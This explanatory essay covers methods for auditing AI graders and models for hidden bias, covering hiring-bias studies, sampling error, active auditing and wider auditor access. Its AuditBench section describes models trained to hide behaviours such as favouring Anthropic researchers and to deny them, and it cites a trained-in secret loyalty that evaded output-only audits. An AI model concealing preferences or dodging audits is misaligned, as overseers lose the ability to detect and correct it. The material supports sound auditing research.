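A grader can pass a simple test but show a bias when the prompt resembles real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job candidates, using real information technology résumés with the names changed to signal race and gender. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

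With a simple prompt, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by at most about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap in any setting was about 12 points when averaged over the four wordings, and 15 points for a single wording. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

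The researchers could no longer measure a bias when the three commercial models had to reason before answering. The bias returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The study doesn't establish why these details matter. Meta's description praised diversity, but removing those phrases left the bias about the same size. Demanding the top 10% may matter partly because it changes which candidates are borderline. The models might also recognise a bare prompt as a test more easily than a realistic one. Whatever the cause, finding no bias under one prompt is weak evidence that there is none under another. Even the realistic prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description.

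*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models still favoured women when the prompts, companies and résumé format were Japanese. But the direction of a preference can differ between the outputs of a single hiring process. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues had five models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

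Some of that gap came from the wording, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". When 300 résumés had the same descriptions in both versions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Keita and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks used different résumés and mostly different models, so their results don't show that any one model favours women for interviews and men for pay. The results are still a reason for testers to use the deployed grader's own instructions and check every output that affects the decision.

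### Test items that differ from real ones

Even with the right instructions, a test can give the wrong average if its items differ from those the grader meets in use. Suppose supplier A's name adds 0.6 points to software bids and nothing to building bids. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 0.3 points. If only 10% of the real bids are for software, the average in use is 0.06. A tester who knows the real mix can correct for this:

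average effect in use = Σ (category's share of real items × effect in that category)

Outside testers often don't know the mix of inputs in real use. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove that the resulting error in a measured gap between groups can be as large as the largest difference between any set of inputs' share of the test and its share of real use. If that difference is 10 percentage points, the measured gap can be wrong by 10 points. This is a worst case, which the researchers construct deliberately.

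The researchers also give a realistic example, in which a model trained on Californian data predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. The shares of men and women it classifies as high earners differ by only 0.01. When they tested the same model on people from other states, the measured gap was wrong by 0.13 on average. An auditor who relied on data from Nebraska, Utah or any of four other states would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

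Counterfactual pairs avoid part of this error because they compare two versions of the same person, while the Californian measure compares different men and women. The mix of people still affects the average, as the mix of bids does.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that companies give auditors a sample of cases with the model's decisions, after adding noise or generating artificial copies to protect privacy. A tester could use such a sample to build more realistic pairs, but would have to trust the company to prepare it honestly.

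### Searching without knowing what to look for

When the tester has no particular preference or circumstances in mind, they have to search for both. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches succeed. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. Some of these behaviours resemble hidden biases in graders. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. However, these are chat models, so the success rates don't transfer directly to graders.

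An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The search succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a text instead of replying | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
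| The tester writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had the same three tools without the helper, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no more than with chat alone. The variety of inputs therefore seems to have mattered more than the tools. The agent also underused some tools. Without the helper, it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

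The agent could easily find behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery, by chatting with the model, but it rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers that way. When it could use the helper's prompts to make the model write users' messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that examine internal activity helped with this behaviour.

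Success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviours. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge during a model's main training. The test was also generous in allowing ten guesses.

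Testers can't use the most successful tools on every grader. Many commercial interfaces don't let testers write part of the model's reply or have the model continue raw text, and a reward model that returns only a number produces no text. The lesson about varied inputs still applies to both kinds of grader.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), output-only audits missed a narrow preference that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured.

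### Letting earlier results choose the next test

A tester who knows which gap to measure but has a limited budget can save many queries by choosing items based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this for the gap in a grader's accuracy between two groups. Accuracy is again measured by AUC, which is how well the grader ranks positive cases above negative ones.

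1. The tester submits a small starting sample that covers both groups.
2. Software trains two small stand-in models to approximate every score received so far. One makes the gap between the groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can.
3. The tester submits the items on which the two stand-ins disagree most.
4. The process repeats until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together.

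The researchers compared this with stratified sampling, which draws items at random within each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a target.

| Grader | Target error | Stratified sampling | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
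| GPT-4.1-mini judging professions | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judging professions | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a favourable case, because the researchers had planted a large gap of about 0.14. The gaps in GPT-4.1-mini were only 0.02 to 0.045. On that model, the method had larger errors than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the small stand-ins match it poorly. The true gap also fell outside the calculated limits more often than with the hate-speech detector.

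The method needs a lot of computing power and a large set of items with known correct answers and known groups. It also measures only a gap the tester has already named, so it wouldn't discover an unsuspected preference for one supplier's hospital software. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating a narrow range as a certificate of fairness, because it covers only one measure, one set of items and one moment.

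### A lower limit on the number of queries

If a preference could be anywhere, testers have to search for it, whatever method they use to choose items. Suppose a grader may favour supplier A in one of 100 equally common categories, and nothing suggests which one. In the other 99, it answers exactly as a fair grader would. A tester who tries 50 categories has a 50% chance of including the affected one, and needs to try 95 for a 95% chance.

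Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, prove a general version of this limit. Their auditor submits sets containing one item from each group and sees only how the model's decisions on those items compare. The aim is to predict the comparisons correctly for all but a share ε of such sets. If the permitted chance of failure is small and fixed, the number of queries in the worst case must be at least proportional to

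max{D, min(s, 1/ε)}

Both D and s depend on the patterns of preference the model might have. The star number, s, is the size of the largest group of sets in which the model could depart from its usual behaviour on any one of them without changing its answers on the others. In the example with 100 categories, s is 100. D is a more general measure of how freely the comparisons can vary from one set to another.

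The researchers also give a procedure that comes close to this limit when ε is small. It keeps a list of every pattern consistent with the answers so far and skips any query on which all the remaining patterns agree. To use it, the auditor must know the full range of possible patterns, which nobody does for a large language model. The procedure also assumes that the model answers consistently and that the company doesn't falsify the answers. A second version tolerates some false answers by repeating each query on similar items, provided that wrong answers remain a minority. Auditing a grader whose scores vary between runs would take more queries than the formula gives.

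The limit applies to finding where a preference occurs. The number of random queries needed to estimate only the overall average depends on the required precision, not on s or D. But a preference in a rare category barely changes that average, so estimating the average takes fewer queries but misses the preference.

### Wider access

This difficulty is central to Casper and colleagues' argument for giving auditors access to more than inputs and outputs. Auditors can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the inputs they choose affect what they find. A company that knows the tests can also change the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying problem.

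Access to a model's weights could provide evidence that covers many inputs at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. Output tests that find no tailoring can only add examples in which the model didn't do it. It would be stronger evidence against tailoring if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's internal activity. But a classifier that succeeded wouldn't show that the model tailors its answers, because a model can represent a fact without using it in a decision.

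Karvonen and Marks provide some support for this argument. They used simple artificial texts to locate the internal directions associated with race and gender in open models, then neutralised those directions while the models judged real résumés. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below one percentage point, and always below 2.5, even with the company details that had made the written instructions ineffective. However, Karvonen and Marks already knew which attributes to look for. In *AuditBench*, where the agents didn't know this, tools that examined internal activity helped them less than varied prompts did.

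Information about how developers built a grader may therefore be more useful for finding unknown preferences. The training data, the choice of raters and the results of internal tests can suggest where to look. For example, if the raters were unrepresentative, an auditor can test for the biases that group is likely to have. Each pattern that such information rules out can reduce s or D in the formula above, which lowers the number of queries needed.

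To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could add legal protection.

Testing outputs is still worthwhile when a company refuses wider access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that output-only access carries fewer risks than wider access and that it shows how the system would behave in practice. It shows this only if the test inputs and instructions resemble those in actual use. A company that won't share its model weights may still agree to disclose the grader's instructions and the share of items in each category and language, which would let a tester sample every category and weight the results correctly.
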